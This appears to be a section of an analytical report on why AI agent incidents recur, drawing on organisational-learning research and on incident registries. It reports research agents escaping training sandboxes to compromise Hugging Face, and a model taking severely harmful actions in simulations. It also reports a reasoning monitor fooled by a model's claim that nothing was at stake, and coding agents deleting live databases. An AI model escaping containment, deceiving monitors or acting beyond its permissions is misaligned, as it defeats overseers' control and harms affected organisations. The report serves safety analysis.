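| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face | 16 July (by Hugging Face) and 21 July 2026 |

All the cases with known dates happened before the first disclosure. The two undated cases almost certainly did too, since Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. The companies disclosed their cases one after another, so news coverage through August and September made it seem as if each was repeating OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI's disclosure prompted at least Anthropic to look for past cases.

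The record shows that OpenAI failed to learn from its own warnings in May and June. Outsiders could not have used those warnings because OpenAI had not published them. An earlier announcement might have led Anthropic to start its search before some of its own incidents, but that depends on dates in the spring that Anthropic has not given.

### Responses by level of control

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running, on 20 July, and cut the research sandboxes off from the package server, which it then removed from them entirely. On 25 July it stopped all work with the research model that had driven the intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on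 hold.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Anthropic built a classifier (an automatic detector) that blocks escape attempts before they run, and drew up rules for outside testers. The table places the main responses on the hierarchy of controls.

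| Response | Level |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: no live internet in frontier training | Elimination, as long as no indirect route remains |
| OpenAI: no shared package server in research sandboxes | Elimination of the route the agents used |
| Both: stronger sandboxes and blocked outgoing traffic | Engineering control |
| Anthropic: a classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the task | Engineering control |
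| Both: pauses in training or testing | Administrative; the hazard is absent only while the pause lasts |
| Anthropic: testers check before a run that the sandbox is closed and the task solvable | Administrative |
| Anthropic: prompts that state which systems are off limits | Administrative |
| OpenAI: voluntary targets of six or 12 business days for disclosing simpler cases | Administrative |

OpenAI's removal of live internet access ranks highest, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion by itself, because the ExploitGym sandbox already lacked direct access. The change does close a second route, a controlled web connection that some training runs had and that agents misused in May. To block indirect routes, OpenAI relies on several layers of isolation, so that compromising one service is not enough to escape. It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries.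 OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the models' findings.

Anthropic's rules for testers require strong controls but depend on people to apply them. A contractor under pressure could skip the check that the network is closed, and Irregular says it usually turns evaluations around in 48 to 72 hours. The rule would become a forcing function if the software blocked each run until an automatic check had confirmed that the network was closed.

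The evidence on how well these measures work comes from the companies' own simulations. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had acted, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, which is still far too often to rely on them. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

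In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut the rate at which agents attacked outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result doesn't fit the hierarchy well, because an effect that large is surprising for a measure that consists partly of instructions. However, OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, and the combination may not always achieve so large a reduction. Companies also run these tests many thousands of times, so even a very small remaining rate could produce another incident.

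### Incidents since July

OpenAI's containment failed at least once more. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Internet access alone is only a near miss, but this one happened two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, at the company with the most reason to prevent it. The move to offline training followed within weeks. OpenAI now automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

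None of the break-ins described here has a known date after 21 July. That is encouraging, but the delays in the table mean that later break-ins may not be public yet. Anthropic took eight months to find and publish its January case. At that pace, an intrusion from August 2026 would not become public until April 2027. Better monitoring should shorten the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have described their monitoring in detail.

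## Theory: four explanations for repeated incidents

Organisations may repeat known failures because they have not heard of them. Faster disclosure prevents repeats only if this explanation is right. It is one of four, each with a different remedy. The last row of the table gives a rival view, that repeats only reflect the growing use of AI agents.

| Explanation | Why failures repeat | What should reduce repeats | What would count against it |
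| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Organisations do not hear of others' failures | Sharing incidents | Organisations that knew of a failure repeat it as often as those that did not |
| Weak remedies | They hear, but respond with rules and reminders | Stronger controls, such as scoped credentials | Rules and reminders work as well as design changes |
| Shared components | The same models, tools and provider settings are in use everywhere | A change at the supplier | The failure is just as common among organisations that share no components |
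| Incentives | The party able to fix the fault does not bear the loss | Legal duties or liability | Suppliers fix faults just as quickly without them |
| Growing use (rival view) | More use brings more incidents at the same risk | Nothing except less use | The risk per use changes |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a single measure can be consistent with more than one. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, is a strong control that a supplier added after bad publicity. If its customers now lose less data, that would support the explanations based on weak remedies, shared components and incentives equally well. To tell the explanations apart, a study has to change one thing at a time, for instance by comparing a control that the supplier switches on for everyone with the same control when each customer has to find it and switch it on.

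*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on how people and organisations learn from failure, and groups the conditions for learning under the three terms in its title. An organisation that never hears of an incident lacks the opportunity to learn, one that does not bear the loss lacks the motivation, and one that can only write another rule arguably lacks the ability. Shared components do not fit this scheme, because a customer does not need to learn anything if the supplier repairs the product.

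### Learning from other organisations' accidents

Sharing information about incidents helps only if organisations act on it. Most of the research on whether they do comes from transport and mining, where public agencies have recorded accidents for decades.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. For each airline and year, they compared the number of events per 100,000 departures with the airline's record over the previous three years, allowing for its size, age and profits. They sorted causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been:

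variety = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose events all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39.

Airlines whose past events had more varied causes went on to have fewer events. One standard deviation more variety went with about 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied failures lead investigators to look beyond the person who made the mistake. An executive told them about two accidents at one airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, mechanics forgot to refit covers on the engines. The pilot and the mechanics had all been hurrying to keep flights on time, which the airline noticed only because it had two such different accidents to explain.

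In their results, however, having had more errors of a given type did not reduce an airline's later errors of that type, except in events with a single cause. The PocketOS deletion had several causes, so on this evidence even its victim might not get better at avoiding a similar incident.

Only airlines that flew many types of aircraft improved as the industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan measured that experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, which also rises as technology and regulation improve. The finding is therefore weak evidence that information from other airlines caused the improvement. In their example of a lesson that did not spread, British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made them.

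*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) provides more direct evidence, from an analysis of accident costs at the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned mainly from their own experience when their accident rates were close to their targets. When their rates were far from target, they learned less from their own accidents and more from other railroads'. If software companies behave the same way, those whose agents seem to perform about as well as expected will give the least attention to other companies' incidents.

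In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) re-examined the same industry and period and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. But the lessons came mostly through regulation and recommendations from outside investigators. This only partly supports the missing-information explanation, because it suggests that news of an accident does little until somebody works out what others should change and presses them to do it.

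The clearest effect sizes come from coal mining. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in US mines from 1983 to 2006. The data covered 938 fatal incidents and 20,864 mines, according to a summary from Madsen's university, BYU. A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A fatal accident at another mine cut the risk by only 2.5–3%.

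That second figure is small, but it applies to every other mine in the country. If all mines are equally risky, a 2.5% reduction at 34 mines prevents as many accidents as an 85% reduction at one, and the US had far more than 34 other mines. Most of the accidents prevented after a disaster may therefore have been prevented at other mines. Regulation may again be part of the reason, since the effect on other mines grew after three or four years, which BYU attributes to tighter rules.

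Some of this learning may not be real. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts at a task with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so the data contained no learning. They then ran a standard analysis, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about three percentage points.

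The false result arises because successes accumulate between one failure and the next while the count of past failures stays the same, and every such run by definition ends in a failure. The analysis therefore links more past successes to a higher chance of failure, and offsets this by assigning past failures a protective effect. When Bennett and Snyder applied a better method to real liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

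They list the airline study and the 2007 railroad study among those with similar designs, but did not rerun either. The airline study is probably less affected by this problem than most, because it counted only the last three years of events, so its totals could not grow indefinitely, and because its main result concerns the variety of causes. However, variety was closely correlated with the number of past events (0.82), so the problem may still affect that result.

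### Forgotten lessons and weak remedies

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who worked on plant safety at the British company ICI, argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that organisations have no memory. The people who remember an accident move on, and their successors drop precautions whose purpose they do not know. Madsen's findings on mines fit this explanation well. He notes that 37% of mining employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only 40% of those present at an accident are still there after two years and 10% after five, roughly when the protective effect disappears. His data could not show that turnover caused the effect to disappear.

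The case for stronger controls applies even to organisations that know about every past incident. A rule works only while people remember and follow it, but an access key without permission to delete a database will still lack that permission after the whole team has left.

Two collisions on single-track railway lines in Norway, at Tretten and 25 years later at Åsta, show that a well-known lesson can achieve little, and more information would not have helped much in either case. According to *Organizational effects of experience from accidents* (Braut, Solberg and Njå, 2014), the Tretten investigators recommended technical barriers against human error, and the Åsta investigators recommended continuing work on safety management that had begun before the accident. The paper concludes that neither accident produced new insights, and that people saw each as confirming changes they had already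 agreed.

In September 2026, IBM commissioned a poll of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of those said they had changed their AI governance policy in response (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Some of the other 60% may have fixed the technical fault and left the policy alone, so this is weaker evidence of inaction than it looks. The 40% may also be no safer than the rest, because a new policy is only an administrative control.

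Research by the British standards body BSI found that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the last year and 38% have an AI governance programme (BSI, *Human by Design*, 2026). The October 2026 study also found that 47% have a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, 2026), compared with 29% the year before (AI Data & Analytics Network, *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*).

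The rise is encouraging, though different samples could account for part of it. BSI also sells certification and training, so it benefits when companies worry about their governance. If the 47% is about right, more than half of organisations have no regular way to turn another company's incident into a change in their own systems. Even those with a process may not change their systems, since a company can log an incident carefully and then only send everyone a reminder.

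### Shared components

Brian Toft and Simon Reynolds argued in *Learning from Disasters* (1994) that similar accidents happen in different organisations because the organisations are alike in some way. They may be in the same business, or in different businesses that use the same components or techniques. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, for example, are in different businesses, but both had connected a coding agent to a cloud host that deleted data and backups together.

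A supplier's fault can affect many customers at once. Ezell and colleagues write that problems in an agent's training or standing instructions can cause "entire classes of incidents". Their example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made OpenAI's model excessively flattering. OpenAI had not foreseen this, because the individual changes had looked beneficial. Customers could not have prevented it by learning from one another.

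Companies could protect themselves by using different models if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using answers from more than 350 language models. For each pair of models, it looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Test set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
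| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Switching from one to the other may therefore change very little for a customer.

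Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even though the firms used a mix of models. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions and résumés, which differ from the situation of an agent about to delete a database. The comparison with random choice also somewhat exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong answers seem more plausible than others to anyone. The simulations by Wang and colleagues are closer to the agent's situation, and all five models in them did harm when the hazard was present.

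Correlated errors matter most to companies that have a second model check the first one's commands. Suppose each model misses 10% of dangerous commands. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same ones, the second model adds no protection. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models as judges. The judges overrated less accurate models because both had made the same mistakes.

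The shared-components explanation therefore needs qualifying, because which organisations a fix protects depends on which supplier makes it. If a developer improves its model, only its own customers are protected, and other models may go on making the mistake. A database host can protect all its customers, whichever agent they use, by delaying deletions.

### Incentives

When an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer bears most of the loss, but the host is often better able to prevent the next deletion. An earlier customer had told Railway about the gap in its API, but Railway closed it only after the PocketOS deletion made the news and so harmed Railway too. The delay fits the incentives explanation, but it could also have happened because support staff didn't pass the complaint on to the engineers.

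Responsibility is often unclear as well. BSI (2026) observes, in a foreword to a report on accountability, that companies that depend on suppliers' technology can struggle to identify where responsibility starts and ends, and who is liable. Companies that don't expect to pay for an incident have little reason to prevent another. If the incentives explanation is right, repeats will fall once a law or contract settles who is responsible.

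Evidence from older industries is mixed. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute in the US, studied railroad accidents before and after the Staggers Act of 1980, which removed many economic controls on railroads. The center attributes about 89% of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the act, and little of it to safety regulation. One possible reason it gives is that safety rules often prescribe a design, so companies focus on compliance rather than results.

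This conflicts with Dahlin and Baum, who found that regulation helped railroads learn. Much else changed over those 35 years, so 89% is far too precise a share to credit to one law, but the decline in railroad accidents has more than one possible explanation. Haunschild and Sullivan found no link in the airline data between an airline's profits and its later rate of events, so having more money to spend on safety may not be enough to lower that rate.

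Liability could also make the missing-information problem worse, because it gives companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, a management researcher, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said perhaps 2–5%, but admitted that 70–90% were treated as blameworthy. Edmondson concludes that many failures go unreported as a result. Madsen likewise recommends that accident investigations spend less effort on punishment and more on finding out what happened. A legal duty to report incidents might avoid part of this conflict if it penalised companies for concealing incidents rather than for having them.

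### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic than any of the four explanations. Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It concerns systems that have both interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling, where one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. In such systems, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, and extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity.

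*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) contrasts this with high reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can prevent accidents even in hazardous systems. Airlines are hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic view, since they operate complicated machines with very few fatal accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan report that Perrow himself later suggested airlines might do better than other industries partly because information about errors spreads efficiently among them.

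The PocketOS deletion has features of a normal accident. Several faults combined that were each tolerable alone, and nobody had time to react. But Perrow's theory is better at explaining why accidents continue than why the same one returns. If accidents come from unforeseen combinations of faults, the next should usually look different from the last. Agents with excessive access to live data are now a well-known problem, and removing that access would block many different combinations.

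Where the theory does apply, it predicts that fixing each fault after an accident will do little to reduce the total number of accidents. OpenAI's repairs to its package server failed in roughly this way. The theory implies that the remedy is to simplify the system, as OpenAI later did by removing the server, or to loosen the coupling, as Railway did by delaying deletions.

### Growing use and a worked example

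The rival explanation is that incidents recur because more organisations use AI, regardless of how well they learn from past incidents. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share of businesses with ten or more employees that use some form of AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. This is only a rough guide to the use of agents, because the figure covers every kind of AI and doesn't measure how heavily firms use it. Still, if use roughly triples and the risk per use stays the same, the number of incidents will also roughly triple.

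Each of the four explanations gives a reason why the risk of a well-known failure would stay the same from one year to the next, even though people have had time to fix it. Growing use cannot explain this, although it can explain why the number of repeats rises.

The number of repeat incidents can depend heavily on who makes the fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 deployments of an agent each have a 0.1% chance per year of deleting live data, which gives 10 expected incidents. If the ten victims fix the fault completely and nobody else does anything, the next year's expected total is 9,990 × 0.001, or 9.99. If the supplier instead makes a change that reaches 90% of deployments and removes 90% of the risk there, the expected total is 1.9, with 0.9 from the 9,000 deployments that have the change and 1 from the 1,000 that don't.

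The last column of the table is for twice as many deployments, on the assumption that the supplier's change, or news of the incidents, reaches the same share of them.

| Response (invented figures) | Expected incidents, 10,000 deployments | Expected incidents, 20,000 deployments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody changes anything | 10 | 20 |
| Only the ten victims fix the fault | 9.99 | 19.99 |
| News of the incidents leads half of all deployments to fix it | 5 | 10 |
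| The supplier removes 90% of the risk in 90% of deployments | 1.9 | 3.8 |

If sharing news of the fault gets it fixed in half of 20,000 deployments, 10 incidents still occur, the same number as at the start. Sharing has halved the risk per deployment, but the total doesn't show this. To match the supplier's change, sharing would have to get the fault fixed completely in 81% of deployments.

The example assumes that every deployment is equally risky, which favours the supplier. If all the risk came from 100 careless deployments, each with a 10% chance of an incident, repairs by ten victims would lower the expected number of incidents from 10 to 9. Even then, most of the risk would remain with people who had not yet had an incident.

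Real totals also vary by chance. When the expected number is 10, the actual number will often be anywhere from 7 to 13, so a reader could not tell from a single year's count whether victims had learned anything. A fall to one or two incidents would be much harder to explain by chance.

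## Registry studies: what incident catalogues record and whether they prevent repeats

A shared catalogue of incidents should reduce repeats if organisations repeat known failures because they have not heard of them. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database on this reasoning. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he wrote that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of its failures.

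McGregor expected product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers to search the database before they built or launched something. In one of the paper's examples, a social network is about to introduce automatic translation, and its risk officer searches for "translate". The search returns 40 reports, including the arrest of a user whose "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The officer learns that nobody can yet rule out such errors, but that clearly labelling machine translations reduces the risk.

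An incident catalogue prevents a repeat only if somebody searches it at the right moment and knows what to search for. Crane did not know that his key for web domains could delete a database, so he had no reason to look up past deletions.

### How cases enter the catalogues

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. The current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), require a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the account. To decide whether the AI helped cause the harm, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

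The database includes a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. By the same rule, editors would probably leave out a case where a built-in check refused an agent's deletion request. The database therefore omits much of the evidence about which safeguards work.

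The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD gives two figures for how many events pass this step, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether they belong together. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, so a single incident that stays in the news can look like a repeat.

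The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, covers only agents and has the strictest evidence rule of the three. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes what happened. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They set aside another 52 leads whose sources they could not retrieve. A record can describe one deleted database or an attack campaign with many victims.

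### What the labels leave out

A catalogue of failures also needs to record why they happened. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) argue that incident records help to prevent repeats only if editors label them well. At the time, 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents had labels from its scheme for causes of failure. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe that the database hosts several labelling schemes and that nobody has applied any of them to all of its incidents.

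Some labels are also too general to act on. On the Replit page of the AI Incident Database, software has classified the deletion as "lack of capability or robustness". That label suggests waiting for a better model and omits that the application used one database for both testing and live data, a setup Replit has since changed.

### How the variant rule hides repeats

When the same system fails again in the same way, the AI Incident Database files the repeat as a "variant" under the first incident. The first variant of Incident 1152, for example, would be numbered 1152.1. McGregor and colleagues expected widely used models to produce thousands of variants.

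If a coding agent deleted ten customers' databases in the same way, the incident database would list one numbered incident and nine variants under this rule. A count of incident numbers would then show a single failure and miss the repeats that one supplier could most easily stop.

Repeats of an incident in different products do not count as variants. Editors can only link them as "related incidents", and Atherton and McGregor warn that such a link does not prove a common cause. A reader would have to notice the resemblance between the Replit and PocketOS incidents without help.

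Editors may also open a new incident for a variant if merging the two would hide different people, places or responses. This is sensible, but it makes the count depend on editors' judgement, and they sometimes have little information. Paeth and colleagues mention crashes of the same model of self-driving car, where the reports often lack the technical details that would show whether the causes were the same. Sidhu and colleagues still list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

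Showing a count of variants beside each incident number would solve part of this with little effort, if people submitted the variants. To find repeats across products, editors would need to label the causal pattern independently of the product's name.

### What the Agent Incident Registry found

Kumar and colleagues separate records by how the event became public. They also identify 336 records in which a generative system (one built on a model that produces text, code or images) took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

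| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative agent acted | With real harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

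The second row, failures without an attacker, is the closest to the database deletions. Of these 92 failures, 87 did harm, but 44 of the 92 involve autonomous physical machines, and in another ten the AI did not act itself. The remaining 38 are failures by generative agents, and 34 of those did harm. Few people publish a harmless mistake, so this high share does not mean that agents' mistakes usually do harm.

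The registry has no count of agent sessions, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The 24% share of records involving real harm mostly reflects who publishes. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The figures on human approval show how easily such data could mislead. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve the agent's important actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. This gap is poor evidence that approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 records with approval were disclosed vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, whatever the safeguards. In a separate calculation on the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues gave each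 group the same mix of disclosure routes, and the shares became 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. The adjusted comparison includes very few harmful cases with approval, so it is not evidence that approval fails either.

The registry also provides little evidence on other safeguards, because 390 records have no information on how controls performed. Its tool access field is "unknown" in every record, so the data cannot show how often agents have more access than they need.

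The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker has planted an instruction in the data the agent reads. A developer who relied on these tests alone would never test a case like PocketOS, which involved no attack. Adding such cases to the tests is a plausible way for a registry to prevent repeats, although nobody could measure this from the registry alone.

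The researchers work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on which cases they collected and how they labelled them. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent. Anaconda would gain from a frightening failure rate, but the researchers repeatedly warn readers not to calculate one.

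### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) give a more dramatic account in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for Cyera, a data-security company that sells a product called Agent Guardian. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a series of prompts to Claude, and reviewed the results by hand. They were left with 344 verified cases and highlight 188 of them.

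It is unclear what the 188 are, because they are described in one place as incidents in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker, and in another as cases that involved companies' live systems. The three categories of incident add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The largest group within those categories is 65 deletions of data or code.

Some of the examples are complaints by single users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report also says that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had already recovered it. Cyera's figures are therefore best treated as a vendor's rough count of published stories. They also do not independently confirm the other catalogues, because Cyera's sources included the AI Incident Database and OECD trackers.

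Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared incidents with use for advanced AI in general and found that use was growing substantially faster. That suggests the risk per use is falling. But the paper's incident index mixes actual harm with near misses, banned accounts and lawsuits, and the paper calls its conclusion "directional but not definitive".

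### Aviation's registries

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The 2020 paper attributes the fall partly to the industry recording and analysing its accidents. Safety equipment and training also improved over those decades, partly in response to accident investigations, so how much the accident records contributed cannot be determined from the fall alone.

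The database that McGregor describes also differs from a collection of news reports. It belongs to the US National Transportation Safety Board and holds the results of expert investigations into what went wrong, and airlines are legally required to report every accident.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is closer to the AI catalogues because reporting is voluntary. Like the Agent Incident Registry, it merges several reports of one event. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA says that the reports cannot show how often events happen or give a stable trend. If reports of a certain mistake fall after a safety warning, pilots may be making it less often or just reporting it less. Finding out which would require separate accident figures and a comparison with pilots who had not received the warning.

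Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study comes closer to testing whether airlines learn from shared experience, but its evidence on that point is weak. Aviation's record makes it plausible that registries help, but it provides no measured effect that we could expect from an AI registry.

### The shared list of software vulnerabilities

Software security has better measurements because scanning companies can often see from outside whether an organisation has repaired a known flaw. The common reference is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each reported vulnerability its own number. It had 141,076 entries when McGregor used it as the second model for the AI Incident Database. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) reports that 467 organisations in 40 countries, mostly software vendors, contribute to the list, and that an entry identifies and describes a flaw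 but gives no direct guidance on repairing it.

Publishing flaws sooner has not been enough to get them repaired quickly. In *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe vulnerabilities, the average time from reserving a CVE number to publishing the details fell to about 33 days in 2024. The median repair still took 1,668 days, more than four and a half years. The paper's explanations include a lack of staff and money, the risk that an update will break something, and incomplete lists of the software an organisation runs.

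Other studies find much faster repairs, but the delays are still long. Research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found that companies fixed about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. At that rate, about half of a fixed set of vulnerabilities would remain open after four months and 13% after a year. Tenable (2026), summarising a Verizon report, gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32. The studies cover different flaws and organisations, and probably measure from different starting points, so their figures are comparable only within each study.

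This evidence counts against the idea that organisations will fix a problem promptly once they can read about it. The CVE list is still useful, because without shared ID numbers companies would struggle to establish that they were discussing the same flaw.

### A list with a duty attached

In 2021 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, started a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A flaw qualifies only if it has a CVE number, attackers have already used it, and a remedy exists. Each entry names the product, the required action and a due date, typically two to three weeks away according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). Federal civilian agencies had to meet that date, but other organisations could treat the list as advice. The exploitation requirement excludes most known vulnerabilities. Bitsight (2024) cites a CISA figure that attackers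 were using fewer than 4% of them.

Bitsight, which scans organisations' systems for security problems, found that the median repair time was 174 days for flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list and 621 days for others, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that the difference depended on severity. Organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

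Part of this gap would exist even without the list. Companies hurry to fix flaws that attackers are using, however they learn of them. Every listed flaw also has a remedy, whereas the comparison group may include some that have none yet. If listing alone prompted action, medium-severity flaws should have shown a clearer effect.

The effect of the duty is a separate matter. The Record reported that the list had a positive effect both inside and outside the federal government. Outside it no duty applied, so any benefit there must have come from the list or the publicity around it. Bitsight's study was global, which means that most of the organisations in it were presumably free to ignore the deadlines. To isolate the duty, a study would need to make this comparison:

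effect of the duty = speed-up for listed flaws at federal agencies − speed-up for listed flaws elsewhere

The overall medians of 174 and 621 days cannot be used for this subtraction. Bitsight found that more than 60% of repairs came after CISA's deadline, but this does not show that agencies disobeyed, because the figure includes organisations that the deadline did not bind. The 2026 study of severe vulnerabilities provides weak evidence that duties help, since healthcare and telecommunications companies made repairs faster than others. The paper assumes that regulation is the reason, but those industries may also have bigger security teams or more to lose from an attack.

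A better test may now be possible because CISA replaced its fixed repair deadlines on 10 June 2026. The new rules, issued as directive 26-04, require agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, urgency now depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can fully automate its use, and how much control they would gain. The rules remain advice for organisations outside government, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. If agencies now repair the deferred flaws more slowly while other organisations keep their previous pace, the difference will indicate how much the old deadlines had sped up repairs.

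The directive also relies on checks on repairs. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), agencies report the status of their vulnerabilities automatically through a dashboard, and those that cannot must file a report by hand every two weeks. CISA can therefore see whether an agency has acted, which the editors of an AI incident catalogue cannot do.

### What an agent registry would need

To change what organisations do, a registry entry needs a causal pattern others can recognise, a named fix, an owner responsible for making it, and a check that the fix was made. Only the exploited-vulnerabilities list has all four, and only for federal agencies.

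| Registry | Causal pattern | Named fix | Responsible owner | Check on the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Optional labels | Only if a published response contains one | Names the alleged developer and deployer, but assigns no repair | None |
| OECD monitor | Type and severity of harm, without the agent's mechanism | None | None | None |
| Agent Incident Registry | Yes, but tool access is always unknown | Only if the source mentions one | Names the vendor, but assigns no repair | None |
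| CVE | A flaw in a named product | No direct guidance | Usually the vendor, by implication | None |
| Exploited-vulnerabilities list | A flaw that attackers have used | Required action | Each federal agency, for its own systems | Dashboard, for federal agencies only |

The AI Incident Database logs what companies do after an incident, but it accepts responses that contain no fix. One is a Facebook statement about a network that had manipulated users. It describes the accounts Facebook removed but, according to the database, gives no details on preventing a recurrence.

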